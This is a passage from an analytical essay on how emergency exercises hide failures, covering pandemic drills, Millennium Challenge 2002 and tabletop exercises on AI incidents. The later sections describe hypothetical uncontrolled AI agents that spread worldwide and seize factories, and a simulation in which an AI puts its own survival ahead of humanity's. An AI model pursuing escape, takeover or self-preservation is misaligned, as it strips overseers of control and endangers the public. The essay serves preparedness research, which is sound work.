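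Few governments seem to publish much of this. In *From Preparedness to Documented Operational Readiness*, Goniewicz, van der Wal and colleagues (2026) examined public documents on health security in the European Union and its close partners. They found evidence of policies and standing arrangements more often than of completed exercises or use in real events. Of 175 observations, 62 recorded an explicit gap, such as a failure to close corrective actions. They point out that a capability may exist without public evidence of it.

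The Cabinet Office's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommendations* (2025) introduced a public dashboard on the inquiry's recommendations, which officials updated in November 2026. The labels on such a tracker can obscure whether a recommendation was carried out as written. In June 2025, for example, the Cabinet Office marked the inquiry's first recommendation as "closed". Hallett had asked for a single ministerial committee on emergencies, chaired by the Prime Minister or the deputy. The government created the committee but put another senior minister, the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, in the chair. That may be a sensible arrangement, but it is not what she recommended.

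Hallett also wants ministers to oversee the repairs more actively. The new committee and an annual statement to Parliament should make it harder for work to lapse unnoticed for a year. But Hancock knew about Cygnus and the board, and found that reassuring. A minister who asks whether there is a programme will usually hear that there is. It would be more useful to ask which repairs have been tested since the last meeting and what the results were.

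The government rejected the inquiry's proposal for an independent statutory body to scrutinise preparedness. Instead, it planned panels of outside experts, which were to start work in April 2026 by reviewing documents and interviewing officials. The government has promised to publish their conclusions and its response, apart from anything classified. Outside experts should be harder to reassure than a department reviewing its own work, but they could still miss a procedure that fails in practice if they only read about it and interview the people responsible.

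Only a retest would show whether a repair worked. Savoia and colleagues note that FEMA's exercise programme already recommends using drills and exercises to test improvements. Most such tests can be small. If the repair was a new contact list, someone can ring ten of the numbers on a Sunday evening. If it was a rule about who decides how to ration treatment, an evaluator can give three hospitals the same case, ask who would decide, and check whether they all name the same person. Someone other than the person who made the repair should run the test, and a failed test should reopen the item.

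A national exercise every three years is not frequent enough on its own to show whether fixes still work. If a quarter of the staff in a coordination centre leave each year, only about 42 per cent of those who took part in one exercise will still be there for the next. Short drills in between would catch fixes that worked at first but later failed, such as a contact list that has gone out of date.

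The case for retesting rests more on reasoning than on evidence. None of this research compared organisations that retested their repairs with those that did not. The closest evidence is NATO's rise from 2 to 56 per cent, which followed better tracking and more attention from senior officers. Nobody knows how many of those 85 lessons would pass a test.

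## How scripted scenarios hide failures

Most large exercises follow a script to some degree, with the main events happening at set times whatever the players do. The scriptwriters therefore decide in advance which failures can appear. A repair can pass such an exercise because it works, or because nothing in the script could have made it fail.

Suppose the managing agent of the block of flats organises a rehearsal for the next burst pipe. He starts it when the plumber arrives, so nobody has to notice the leak or decide whom to call. He assumes the basement key fits and announces that the owner has agreed to shut off the water. The lift company is too busy to take part, so he answers for it, promises an engineer and skips the two-hour wait for her. He follows his timetable and announces at half past three that the water has reached the ground floor, although a tenant closed the stopcock at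 three. The rehearsal goes smoothly, but the residents still don't know whether they could handle a burst pipe.

Organisers of national exercises have done all of these things, usually for understandable reasons.

### Starting in the seventh week

Exercise Cygnus opened in the seventh week of an influenza pandemic that would affect up to half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths. Crimson Contagion also opened in the seventh week, counting from the first American case. By then, in the scenario, the World Health Organization had declared a pandemic.

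Covid-19 shows how much can happen before that point. Britain confirmed its first cases at the end of January 2020 and went into lockdown on 23 March, in the eighth week. Players who joined in week seven would have missed most of the period in which ministers had to decide whether and how to try to stop the virus. Hallett lists this among the limitations of Cygnus, since participants could not test their ability to stop or suppress transmission during the initial response.

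Starting Cygnus late in the pandemic made sense because the exercise lasted only three days. If it had begun with the first patient, it might have ended before any hospital was full. Instead, players had to face questions such as how to ration treatment, and they found that the country's plans could not cope. But no other exercise covered the early weeks on the same scale.

Exercise Alice, held in February 2016, concerned an outbreak of Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), which is caused by a coronavirus. The scenario began with three patients. Participants discussed whether to isolate people by request or by law, and whether to use hotels, as South Korea had. But the outbreak grew only to 50 confirmed cases with 650 possible contacts, whereas South Korea had quarantined about 17,000 people the year before. A system that can telephone 650 people may be useless for a million, and Alice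 would not have exposed that limit.

Hallett found that no exercise in any of the four nations had tested a pandemic-scale outbreak of a new infectious disease. As a result, nobody had practised mass testing, mass contact tracing, compulsory social distancing or a lockdown. When Covid-19 arrived, the government had to build large-scale testing and tracing from scratch.

These omissions followed from the plans. Duncan Selbie, who ran Public Health England, told the inquiry that his agency had never planned to carry out mass testing. If organisers base a scenario on the existing plan and then judge players against that plan, they can find out whether people follow it. They are unlikely to discover what it lacks unless events in the scenario make players ask for it. According to Hallett, officials rarely asked "what if" questions. Nobody in the health department or Public Health England considered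 Alice and Cygnus together and asked how the country might slow a new disease that could cause a pandemic.

The scenarios also left out differences between people. Two experts on health inequality, Clare Bambra and Michael Marmot, examined the material from 12 exercises for the inquiry and found no mention of the particular needs of vulnerable people. A plan that requires everyone to collect medicine from a distribution centre will look sound if nobody in the scenario is housebound.

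### Decisions that players never had to take

In Crimson Contagion, a decision to halt the seasonal influenza vaccine confused several states. The players did not make that decision. HHS explains in a footnote that it "was made prior to exercise conduct", and that it appears in the report only because players were so concerned about it. The exercise could therefore show how badly the agencies explained the decision, but not how they would have reached it. In a real pandemic, someone would have to weigh the benefit of halting vaccination against the harm of leaving people exposed to seasonal influenza, and states would probably want a say.

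The organisers had also decided that the government would use its stockpiled pandemic vaccine as a first dose for people at high risk and for critical workers. Players had to work out how to distribute it, but they did not have to argue about whether to use a vaccine that did not match the virus.

When organisers supply a decision, they imply that somebody had the power to take it, so players don't have to work out who did. This is a serious omission in an exercise about coordination, because players in Crimson Contagion were still unsure who was in charge seven weeks into the scenario. They might have been at least as unsure in the first week, when the decisions were less familiar and nobody had yet declared an emergency.

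### Emergencies that fit the available resources

In March 2015, English health agencies held an exercise to examine whether four specialist hospital centres could treat Ebola. The centres were confident they could treat one patient, but participants raised serious problems with treating several at once. An exercise with only one patient would not have revealed these problems.

Rouse and Parker argue in *Crisis exercises* that organisers too often "play safe" by choosing scenarios that players can already handle and that end within "a neat 8-hour window". They blame politics, an aversion to risk and the fear of losing face. Both are practitioners, one at an oil-spill response company and the other at a consultancy, and they give no figures for how common this is. Other practitioners describe similar pressures. For *Major challenges and barriers for successful management of health exercises*,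 Farahmandnia, Sartipi and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 managers in the Iranian health system with experience of disaster exercises. The managers reported problems that included weak scenarios and leaders who regarded drills as a performance. Leaders who want a good performance have little reason to ask for a harder scenario, such as one with a second Ebola patient.

Critics say the Crimson Contagion exercises made the emergency too easy. The Hill's *Crisis experts* reports that the Covid Crisis Group, a panel that studied the American response to Covid-19, said the exercises did not account for spread by people without symptoms and assumed that medicines would be available immediately.

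HHS's own description of the scenario supports the complaint about symptoms. Some tourists board their flights in China feeling well and fall ill on the way home, but HHS doesn't mention anyone infecting others before feeling ill. Such spread matters most in the early weeks, when officials try to contain a disease by finding and isolating the sick, and the exercise skipped those weeks. But it would still have mattered in week seven, for example to an employer relying on sick staff to stay at home.

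The complaint about medicines is only half right. In the exercise, one class of antiviral drug worked against the fictional virus from the start and the government had a partly useful vaccine in store, while doctors facing Covid-19 in early 2020 had neither. But supplies were short, and HHS concluded that the country could make enough of almost none of the medicines and equipment it would need. Players practised sharing out scarce medicines, but not responding to a disease for which no medicine existed, when slowing the spread would have been almost the only option.

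### Absent organisations and skipped waiting

Cygnus ran without 34 of the 42 local resilience forums. Hallett describes local responders as absolutely essential to pandemic planning and criticises the exercises for not adequately involving them. In a simulated crisis meeting, a minister's decision to move hospital patients into care homes may seem feasible if nobody in the exercise has to find the beds.

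A control cell can answer for absent organisations, as the one in Crimson Contagion did where necessary for the 38 states not playing. This keeps the exercise moving, but the cell's staff can give only the answers they think of, and they may not know that a county's only trained planner has just resigned. They are also easier to reach than a real official in a crisis, since answering players is their job. If nobody scripts a flood of requests from the missing states, the federal stockpile will seem under less pressure than if all 50 states were asking for ventilators.

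Long delays are also hard to represent in an exercise. HHS expected to wait two months or more for money from Congress, which could not fit into a four-day exercise. Players pointed out the delay, but none of them had to run a response in the sixth week without the money. Some failures appear only after a long wait, as staff become exhausted, temporary arrangements lapse and neighbouring agencies lose patience with one another.

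### Millennium Challenge 2002

The best-documented dispute over a script concerns Millennium Challenge 2002, a war game that Congress ordered and U.S. Joint Forces Command ran. It lasted from 24 July to 15 August 2002 and cost $250 million, according to the National Security Archive (2024), a group that obtains and publishes government records. The exercise combined computer simulation with live forces and involved more than 13,500 service members. It was meant to assess "rapid decisive operations", a new concept for winning wars quickly, in a fictional conflict set in 2007.

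The American side was called Blue. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the opposing side, Red. He set out his objections in a secret report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), which the Pentagon partly declassified in 2024, eleven years after a researcher requested it.

Van Riper knew that Blue could intercept electronic messages, so he sent his most sensitive orders by courier. When Blue issued an ultimatum that expired on 27 July, he decided to strike first. Red attacked partly from commercial ships and defeated the simulated American battle group in ten minutes.

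A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience judged from the simulation's results that Blue had lost major warships and amphibious ships. The control cell ruled that Blue had lost only four ships, none of either type. Van Riper wrote that the control cell had based the losses on the "minimal ships needed to enable Blue JTF [joint task force] to continue the exercise".

He also objected to a series of restrictions, and recorded the reasons that the organisers gave for them:

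| What the organisers did | Their reason | What this could hide |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped 17 days before play, in which Blue's forces reached the Gulf unopposed | Blue could not revise its orders during the gap | Whether Red could have delayed or damaged the deployment |
| Stopped Red from starting significant attacks between 9 p.m. and 9 a.m. | Too few staff to run Blue's side around the clock | Whether Blue could sustain a continuous fight |
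| Refused to let terrorists shoot down a transport aircraft | The computer run that tracked the deployment could not be interrupted | How Blue would cope with disrupted transport |
| Refused to let Red use chemical weapons | Out of character for Red's commander; later, too highly classified | Whether Blue's landings could succeed under chemical attack |
| Ordered Red's forces on two of four islands to surrender | Blue could not gather enough force to attack all four | Why Blue was too weak |

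On 29 July the exercise director began sending instructions straight to Red's chief of staff, bypassing Van Riper, because the organisers needed the simulated battle to match the live landings, which had a fixed date. One message said that Red would first expose its air defences to Blue's strikes, and that the controllers would switch off any the strikes failed to destroy. From then on, Blue's landings could go ahead whether or not its attacks had worked.

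The script also produced some of Blue's apparent successes. Blue fired 67 more missile interceptors than would have existed in 2007, even on optimistic assumptions about production. Its commander praised a planned raid as proof that a new intelligence database was useful, but the information had come directly from staff in the control cell. Intelligence staff in the cell also assumed, as Blue did, that Red would switch to mobile and satellite phones that Blue could intercept once Blue had destroyed Red's communications network. They had played Red's responses on that basis, and gave up the assumption only after detailed briefings on Van Riper's methods.

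### The organisers' defence

General W. F. Kernan, the head of Joint Forces Command, answered the criticism at a Pentagon briefing that September, transcribed in *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). He had chosen Van Riper himself, partly because Van Riper was controversial, and he accepted that much of the criticism was valid from the Red commander's point of view. But he argued that Van Riper had treated the event as an exercise, when it was an experiment meant to examine many concepts.

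Kernan said most of the limits came from using live forces. The large transport aircraft were available for only 36 hours, because the military needed them for real operations. In a war, if a chemical weapon contaminated the landing zone, a commander would wait or land elsewhere. Kernan could do neither, so he told Red not to use the weapon. He regretted promising "free play", since every exercise has constraints, but he denied that anyone had decided the outcome beforehand.

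Kernan admitted that Red had sunk the fleet and gave two reasons why the result was misleading. The real ships in the exercise had to stay in training lanes near the coast, and the simulation moved their electronic counterparts to match. This put the fleet in plain view of an enemy it would normally have fought from beyond the horizon. The simulated ships had also been firing on civilian traffic, so the organisers had switched off some of the ships' defences.

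These faults make the ten-minute defeat poor evidence about a real battle. Van Riper's report corrects for another fault, which had prevented Blue's missiles from hitting air-launched weapons. When the naval expert removed every hit from those weapons, he found that Blue would have lost only one fewer ship. But that calculation does not account for the fleet's position or all of its missing defences. The published material is not enough to determine how many ships Blue would have lost in a better simulation.

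But the control cell's figure of four does not solve this problem. If Van Riper's account is right, the organisers chose it to keep the exercise going, not to estimate what Red's attack would have done. They could instead have recorded the defeat and its known faults, restored the fleet and carried on. At the briefing, Kernan agreed with a journalist that organisers do refloat ships in war games.

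Kernan's defence is stronger for some conclusions than for others. He said of one raid that he cared less about whether the Blue commander won than about how quickly he could gather intelligence, make a decision and pass it on. Organisers can observe those things even if they have fixed the result of the raid. Kernan judged two ideas ready to take forward, a permanent headquarters staff and a group connecting commanders with civilian agencies, and both can be assessed in the same way. He held back two others, the intelligence database and a method of combining military force with other kinds of pressure. This counts in his favour, since an organiser who only wanted to approve the new ideas could have approved all four.

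But Joint Forces Command also called the event the "most extensive and realistic assessment of our concepts to date". It is hard to see how the event could assess whether rapid decisive operations would defeat an enemy after the command took decisions away from the side playing the enemy. Van Riper doubted that anyone could use a scripted event to assess the concepts at all. Such an event can still test the speed of planning, but he seems right that it cannot show who would win.

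Both men had reputations at stake. An account in War on the Rocks, based on interviews with most of the senior officials involved, calls the usual story misleading because it comes mainly from Van Riper. It attributes the exercise's shortcomings to the demands of Congress, misunderstandings about the objectives, and unclear, shifting lines of authority. If this is right, the organisers had the same kinds of failure that exercises are supposed to find. This explanation makes bad faith less likely, but it does not make the scripted results more informative.

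### When a script is the right choice

Teaching is the clearest case for a scripted exercise. Someone who is learning to run an emergency operations centre needs to practise opening it, taking a first report and briefing a replacement. If an opponent knocked out the telephones in the first five minutes, she couldn't practise any of this. Rouse and Parker criticise safe exercises but accept that rehearsing routine arrangements can keep skills from fading. They recommend a series of small exercises, each with one purpose, before a large, more challenging one. They also point out that only competent people can test a plan. If untrained players fail, the organisers can't tell whether the plan was bad or the players didn't know it.

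Some important steps would almost never come up without a script. Players in a three-day exercise might contain the outbreak, or spend the whole time arguing about airports, and never have to ration intensive care. If the health service has never practised that decision, it is reasonable to start players in week seven of the outbreak and make them take it. The organisers of Cygnus learned a good deal this way.

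Fixed events also make it easier to compare teams. Suppose one city takes 30 minutes to warn the public about a chemical leak and another takes 50 minutes to warn of contaminated water. The second city may be slower, or it may have had a harder problem. If both receive the same report at the same point in the exercise, the difference in their times is better evidence of which city is slower. The comparison is still unreliable if players know the script, which could happen if the second city hears about the first one's exercise.

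Red struck in the first week of Millennium Challenge, and stopping there would also have wasted much of the preparation and the time of thousands of people. Kernan said he would rather try out ideas like these in simulation, where organisers can rerun an event without keeping troops waiting. In Crimson Contagion, the hospitals had real patients to look after, so the organisers could not let the exercise run until the players had finished.

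*Reframing disaster simulation as a translational systems intervention* (Khorram-Manesh and Carlström, 2026) compares two established designs for disaster training, Medical Response to Major Incident (MRMI) and the Emergo Train System (ETS), and suggests that organisers give something up whichever they choose. In MRMI, people from several agencies follow patients, represented by cards, from the scene to the hospital. They practise set command roles and rules for deciding whom to treat first. In ETS, players move magnetic symbols for patients, staff and equipment around whiteboards. If they send too many patients to one department, a queue forms there.

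MRMI seems better at teaching people who decides what, but it may not show whether the arrangement breaks down under pressure. ETS is better at exposing bottlenecks and poor teamwork, but its materials have less detail on who has the authority to resolve them. Neither is purely scripted or purely free play, but the contrast is similar, because MRMI mainly teaches the intended system while ETS shows more of what happens when the system is overloaded.

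Both designs concentrate on the early rush of patients. Khorram-Manesh and Carlström found that neither has a systematic way to represent tired staff or dwindling supplies over several days. They propose starting with roles and rules, then running a structured incident, then adding disruption. The organisers would next jump forward in time, so that players have to deal with exhaustion, shortages and the results of their earlier decisions. This time jump could reveal failures that a short exercise would miss, whereas the one in Millennium Challenge spared Blue the consequences of a dangerous deployment.

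The proposal is plausible but untested. Khorram-Manesh and Carlström compared 29 documents, including manuals, published evaluations and wider research, but did not test the two designs against each other. Their study can show what players must do under each design, but not which one prepares a hospital better.

A script is therefore useful when organisers want to teach people a known procedure or see how they handle a particular step. It is much less useful for finding out whether a plan would work, because the plan can fail at a point the script skips. The managing agent's rehearsal might be a good way to teach a new caretaker where the stopcock is, but the agent would mislead the owner by then saying that the building was ready for a burst pipe.

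## What exercises about AI incidents have found

Most of the public exercises on AI incidents have been short tabletops, which cannot show whether a response would work. Still, players in several of them concluded that they had no plan to follow and that AI companies held much of the information they needed. Some also found that the right response can depend on who or what caused the harm, a problem that pandemic planners rarely have.

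The largest series of exercises comes from RAND, an American research organisation. Its scenarios are crises that might occur on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. Rich Girven of RAND says the series included 52 sessions in about a year, covering nine scenarios and taking more than 1,400 hours of players' time.

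### The Robot Insurgency scenario

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), one of several RAND reports with that title, describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. The runs took place over two months starting in spring 2025. In each, a different group of 11 to 14 people played the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level officials who advise the US President on national security. Each run lasted two hours and required no preparation. A facilitator chaired the meeting as the National Security Advisor, and an expert briefed the players, who then discussed their options and recommended a course of action to the President.

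In the first turn, a massive cyberattack has hit driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and the systems that control water and power supplies. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States, and intelligence reports describe similar attacks around the world. Players do not learn who is responsible.

The second turn takes place a week later in the game. The government has now confirmed that the attackers were AI agents, which are AI systems that act by themselves, and that nobody controls them. The agents have spread through digital systems worldwide and begun taking over factories. They do not communicate, and nobody knows their goals. The scenario is therefore about loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside anyone's control and is hard or impossible to bring back under it. Smith and colleagues accept that it is unclear how this might happen,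 but thought the possible harm was large enough to justify studying it.

Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Everyone in the fourth group was an official, including three who held or had held posts at the level of the Principals Committee. The third group had one official and 11 analysts, nine of them junior. The runs are therefore better evidence of how well-informed people reason about such a crisis than of what a real cabinet would do.

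### Choosing a response before knowing the culprit

Specialists call the work of finding out who carried out an attack "attribution". All four groups spent part of the first turn on it. This is not surprising, since the organisers had asked them to consider it. What the players added was that they would want very different responses for different culprits, and that the government could not pursue all of these at once:

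| Suspected culprit | Response that players favoured | What it would need from China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and act first to stop further moves, for example against Taiwan | Nothing, as China would be the opponent |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Membership, if possible |
| An uncontrolled AI | Lock down networks quickly to stop it spreading | Rapid cooperation |

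The United States could hardly mobilise its forces against China while asking for China's help with a rogue AI.

Some invented numbers show how officials might approach this choice. Suppose they think there is a 60 per cent chance that China carried out the attack and a 40 per cent chance that an uncontrolled AI did. They estimate the harm from each response as follows:

| Response | Harm if China did it | Harm if an AI did it |
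|---|---|---|
| Mobilise against China | 20 | 100 |
| Cooperate with China | 60 | 10 |

On average, mobilising would cause 52 units of harm (0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 100) and cooperating would cause 40 (0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 10). The officials should therefore cooperate with China even though they think it is probably guilty, because mobilising would do so much harm if they were wrong. Mobilising would be the better choice only if they were more than about 69 per cent sure of China's guilt.

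If they could learn the culprit's identity before choosing, the average harm would fall to 16 (0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 10), which is 24 less than if they cooperated at once. Waiting for a reliable answer would be worthwhile as long as the delay itself did less than 24 units of harm. If the attack did 2 units of harm an hour, they could wait up to 12 hours, but at 12 units an hour they could wait only two.

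The players wanted the government to invest in faster attribution, and this reasoning supports them. But an incident could spread so quickly that even very good investigators would finish too late, and officials would have to act on a guess. Players in all four groups also feared further attacks, and said that not knowing whether more were coming would push them towards more aggressive action. In the example, though, the aggressive choice does the most harm if the guess is wrong.

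Players therefore looked for "no-regret" measures that would make sense whoever was responsible. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. Such measures can still do harm. For example, a hospital that relies on an isolated data centre could lose its patient records. But officials can decide on these measures before a crisis, when they have time to find out which hospitals would be affected.

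All four groups also thought cooperation with China would be vital once they knew an AI was responsible, and they wanted a private channel to Beijing in place beforehand. Such a channel might also help with attribution. If Chinese officials could show that their own networks were under the same attack, China would be a less likely culprit, although the Americans would have to decide whether to believe them.

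### Shutting down some systems and not others

Every group wanted to shut down the most dangerous machines and disconnect the most vulnerable infrastructure while leaving the rest running, but doubted that the government could do it. Nobody had a list of which systems were in use or which were most at risk, so players used the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors instead. A list like this is too general to act on, because a player who wants to protect "energy" still doesn't know which power stations to disconnect.

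Private companies build and run most of these systems, and some of the machines are imported, so the government would need help from many domestic and foreign firms at short notice. The attackers might also have disabled any shutdown command sent over a network, so some players suggested building physical switches into the machines. Two groups discussed how to do this across so many products and how it would affect security and civil rights. A switch that lets the government stop every delivery robot in a city would also be valuable to an attacker.

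Players also did not know how a shutdown would affect the public. Stopping a city's water pumps might protect the pumps from the AI but leave fire crews without water. Smith and colleagues say the government should analyse the side effects of emergency measures in advance. This seems one of their most useful conclusions, because the analysis requires no new technology and would also help in an ordinary cyberattack.

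The scenario described a government considering whether to shut down digital systems, so every group's discussion of a shutdown is weak evidence that real officials would think of one. The players' doubts about whether a shutdown was possible are more informative, because the published outline of the scenario did not state that a selective shutdown would fail.

In the second turn, all four groups also wanted to attack the AI, but they did not know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over a wide area. In the two groups that discussed what to tell the public, some players thought the government might need to encourage people to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would destroy equipment needed for the recovery.

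### Misuse, and when it becomes a crisis

RAND Europe worked with the UK's AI Security Institute and the Canadian research institute Mila to run three sessions for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. In each session, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional AI model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks, and the government had publicly backed and funded the company that made it.

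The officials had no agreed threshold for when these attacks became a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing when they could have been responding. In Cyber Storm IX, CISA and the White House committee similarly disagreed over whether to rate an attack orange or red, but they were rating a single large attack. Criminal misuse of an AI model may consist of many smaller ones. If a hospital loses its booking system on Monday and a port loses its crane software on Thursday, each may look like an ordinary crime, and nobody may feel responsible for assessing them together.

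The officials wanted to agree on triggers in advance. A trigger might be a certain number of essential services failing within a week. This would at least require someone to count the failures. Any such number will sometimes be too high, so ministers would also need to be free to declare a crisis before it is reached.

In another RAND scenario, players disagreed about how much time they had. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, summarise six runs of Two Moonshots, in which China starts a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. An American company then announces that it has already crossed the threshold, and asks the government for support. Players' sense of urgency depended on what they took AGI to be. Those who believed that the first country to build it would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would mean bypassing the government's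 normal procedures. Players who worried more about safety were more willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China. The players had all heard the same briefing, so more information about the Chinese programme might not have led them to agree.

Several other exercises have dealt with people using AI to do harm. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten runs of an exercise with 119 participants, in which an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic while states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Participants' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. In July 2026, members of Congress weighed how to respond to AI-enabled Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure in a war game about China and Taiwan held by the Center for Strategic and International Studies,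 a Washington think tank (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*). In November, NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia brought AI agents into its Crossed Swords exercise as tools for offensive cyber operations (Kovacs, 2026, *NATO's Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training*).

Exercises like these can help officials prepare for faster attacks, but loss of control poses a further problem. A government can threaten or negotiate with another government and can arrest criminals. The players in Robot Insurgency had no obvious way to influence an AI that did not communicate and whose aims they did not know. They asked for research on the psychology of such systems to get some idea of how to talk to one.

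### Relying on the companies

In the European sessions, officials had no trustworthy way to assess FlowGPT's risks themselves, so they had to rely on a voluntary assessment by its developer, which had an interest in understating the risks. The government also had a reason to believe the assessment, since acting against the company meant admitting that ministers had backed the wrong project. Officials wanted their own technical experts, and thought public funding and contracts could give the state leverage to demand more information.

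In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable open-weight model, which anyone could download and run, with few safety limits. This took away much of the participants' leverage, because pressure on FlowGPT's developer could no longer stop the attacks once criminals could switch to the other model.

Players in Two Moonshots faced a similar difficulty, because they had to judge whether the American company's claim about AGI was true while the company was asking for government help. In Robot Insurgency, players noted that most AI experts work in the private sector, so the government might need to form a rapid partnership with AI companies to analyse a rogue system. It would also need the owners of the affected networks to tell it what the AI was doing. If the AI had escaped from an AI company, the government might be asking that same company to explain what had gone wrong.

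The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, used this kind of situation in an exercise at a Johns Hopkins symposium in April 2025. Participants played bodies such as the CIA, the State Department and the Chinese government. They received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI company, followed by signs of foreign interference. In the institute's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025), one participant, Peter Huang, complains that there is "no plan, no manual" for any of these events and doubts that anyone could write one that covered them all. He may well be right, but a plan can still be useful without covering everything. For example, a list of people to call at each company would help in most of these scenarios.

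In June 2024, CISA held the US government's first tabletop exercise with industry on an AI security incident, at Microsoft's offices in Virginia. According to CISA, more than 50 experts took part in the four-hour exercise. Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, OpenAI and Palantir were among the companies represented. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) quotes Clayton Romans, a CISA official, as saying that the exercise helped the agency work out whom to contact in the private sector, and helped companies work out whom to contact in the government.

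A second exercise tested a draft of the playbook that CISA was writing from these lessons, this time with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators that were adopting AI. CISA's web page on the two exercises, *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, lists their objectives but not what went wrong, so it is hard to tell how much the draft improved. Both exercises concerned cyber incidents involving AI-enabled systems, a broader and more familiar subject than an AI that nobody controls.

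The companies also hold their own exercises, but much less is public about them. In October 2026, *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported that senior executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately working through what would follow a catastrophic AI event. They thought the most likely event was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Their planning included worst-case scenarios but focused mainly on the political reaction, particularly educating members of Congress quickly.

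OpenAI told Curi that its teams discuss "a range of potential scenarios" in preparedness exercises and do not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. The companies have not made the design or results of these exercises public, so they may also be rehearsing how to stop a runaway system and warn the government. But the exercises reportedly focus on Congress, while the government players in RAND's scenarios wanted technical help and information from companies during the emergency.

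US agencies now ask for this kind of preparation. NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), written with the National Security Agency and CISA, sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable AI agents. ("Super intelligence" is the current US administration's term for AI in general.) The practices cover incidents in which agents take significant actions that nobody told them to take. They call for companies to prepare their staff to respond, shut down undesired activity, coordinate with anyone affected and notify the government. If companies adopt them, exercises can test specific steps, such as how long a company takes to notify the government.

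### Old failures and new ones

Many of these findings resemble those from pandemics and ordinary cyberattacks. The European officials who lacked a crisis threshold had an authority problem much like that in Cygnus, where nobody had decided what would trigger rationing of treatment. CISA's search for the right contacts in 2024 resembles the problem in Crimson Contagion, where phone numbers for state press officers were missing. The requests for attribution and independent evaluation mostly concern Endsley's second level of situational awareness, since players could see that systems were failing but did not know what the failures meant.

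The AI scenarios also made some of these problems worse. In one run of Robot Insurgency, players pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so any message might be false or reach the wrong reader. The virus in Crimson Contagion could not interfere with conference calls in this way. The Robot Insurgency players wanted a secure system that did not depend on the usual networks. This is harder to provide than the backup layers that GridEx VIII examined, because people know to switch to the next layer when a line goes dead, but a compromised line may seem to work normally while carrying a convincing fake voice.

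Confusion over which agency leads was prominent in Crimson Contagion but is not among the main findings of Robot Insurgency. This difference does not show that AI incidents have a clearer chain of command, because the Robot Insurgency players sat in one room under one chair and heard the same briefing. They had no opportunity to give the President conflicting accounts, as HHS and FEMA did with the White House. If the players had worked from separate headquarters, they might well have disagreed about who was in charge of shutting down the robots.

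### What a two-hour discussion can test

In RAND's exercise, Smith and colleagues wanted to find out which judgments officials would struggle with, what capabilities they would want and which plans someone should write, rather than measure how well the government would perform. Girven describes the goal as preparedness, not prediction. They kept the exercise short and simple so that many different groups could play it. That makes sense when nobody knows what an AI crisis would look like, because a three-day functional exercise would have cost far more and might have tested procedures for the wrong crisis.

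Discussion among senior people works fairly well for revealing a missing plan or a conflict between mobilising against China and cooperating with it.

The format is less suited to showing which capabilities matter most, because players could ask for faster attribution, backup systems and secure communications without paying for them or giving anything else up. HHS's requests after Crimson Contagion have a similar weakness, though HHS had a stronger motive to ask for money. RAND also chose many participants for their interest in AI policy, and its funders include donors known for supporting work on AI risk. RAND says that donors have no influence over its findings, and many of the requests, such as backups for critical infrastructure, would be reasonable for other emergencies too. Still, officials with no prior interest in AI might have chosen different priorities.

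Another limit is that the organisers wrote the second turn beforehand. Groups would learn that the AI had spread worldwide whether they had recommended isolating data centres or preparing for war on the first day. The players could reconsider their first recommendations, but they could not learn from the outcome which would have worked better. The organisers also settled attribution for the players, who went straight from knowing almost nothing to certainty and never had to decide how much evidence was enough. In a real incident, investigators might say that an AI was probably responsible, and some agencies might disagree.

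The week between the turns also removed time pressure. In a fast AI incident, harm caused or driven by AI systems spreads or changes within minutes or hours. The attack in Robot Insurgency was such an incident, but the players met only twice, and other people did the work during the week in between. The players could say that rapid cooperation with China was essential without having to find an interpreter, agree on a message or wait for Beijing to reply.

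As in other tabletops, players recommended actions but did not carry them out. Shutting down a fleet of driverless taxis would in practice require reaching the operator, persuading its lawyers and getting the command to every car.

Smith and colleagues plan to address some of these limits. In later runs, they may give players the ability to attribute the attack quickly, or have the scenario assume that the government has already invested in protecting infrastructure. They may also ask players to criticise a finished playbook. Comparing groups with and without a capability would be an improvement because it could show whether the capability changes players' decisions, though not whether the government could build it or whether it would work during an attack.

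The AI 2027 simulations let players influence events more directly. They take their name and pace from a forecast in which superhuman AI arrives by the end of 2027. Adler, an AI researcher, describes playing the AI in one session. About a dozen people took roles such as the US President and the President's chief of staff, and one person represented everyone working on AI safety. A dice roll determined the AI's values, which made it willing to put its own survival ahead of humanity's interests. Each 30-minute round covered a few months, and a facilitator guided the story based on the players' choices.

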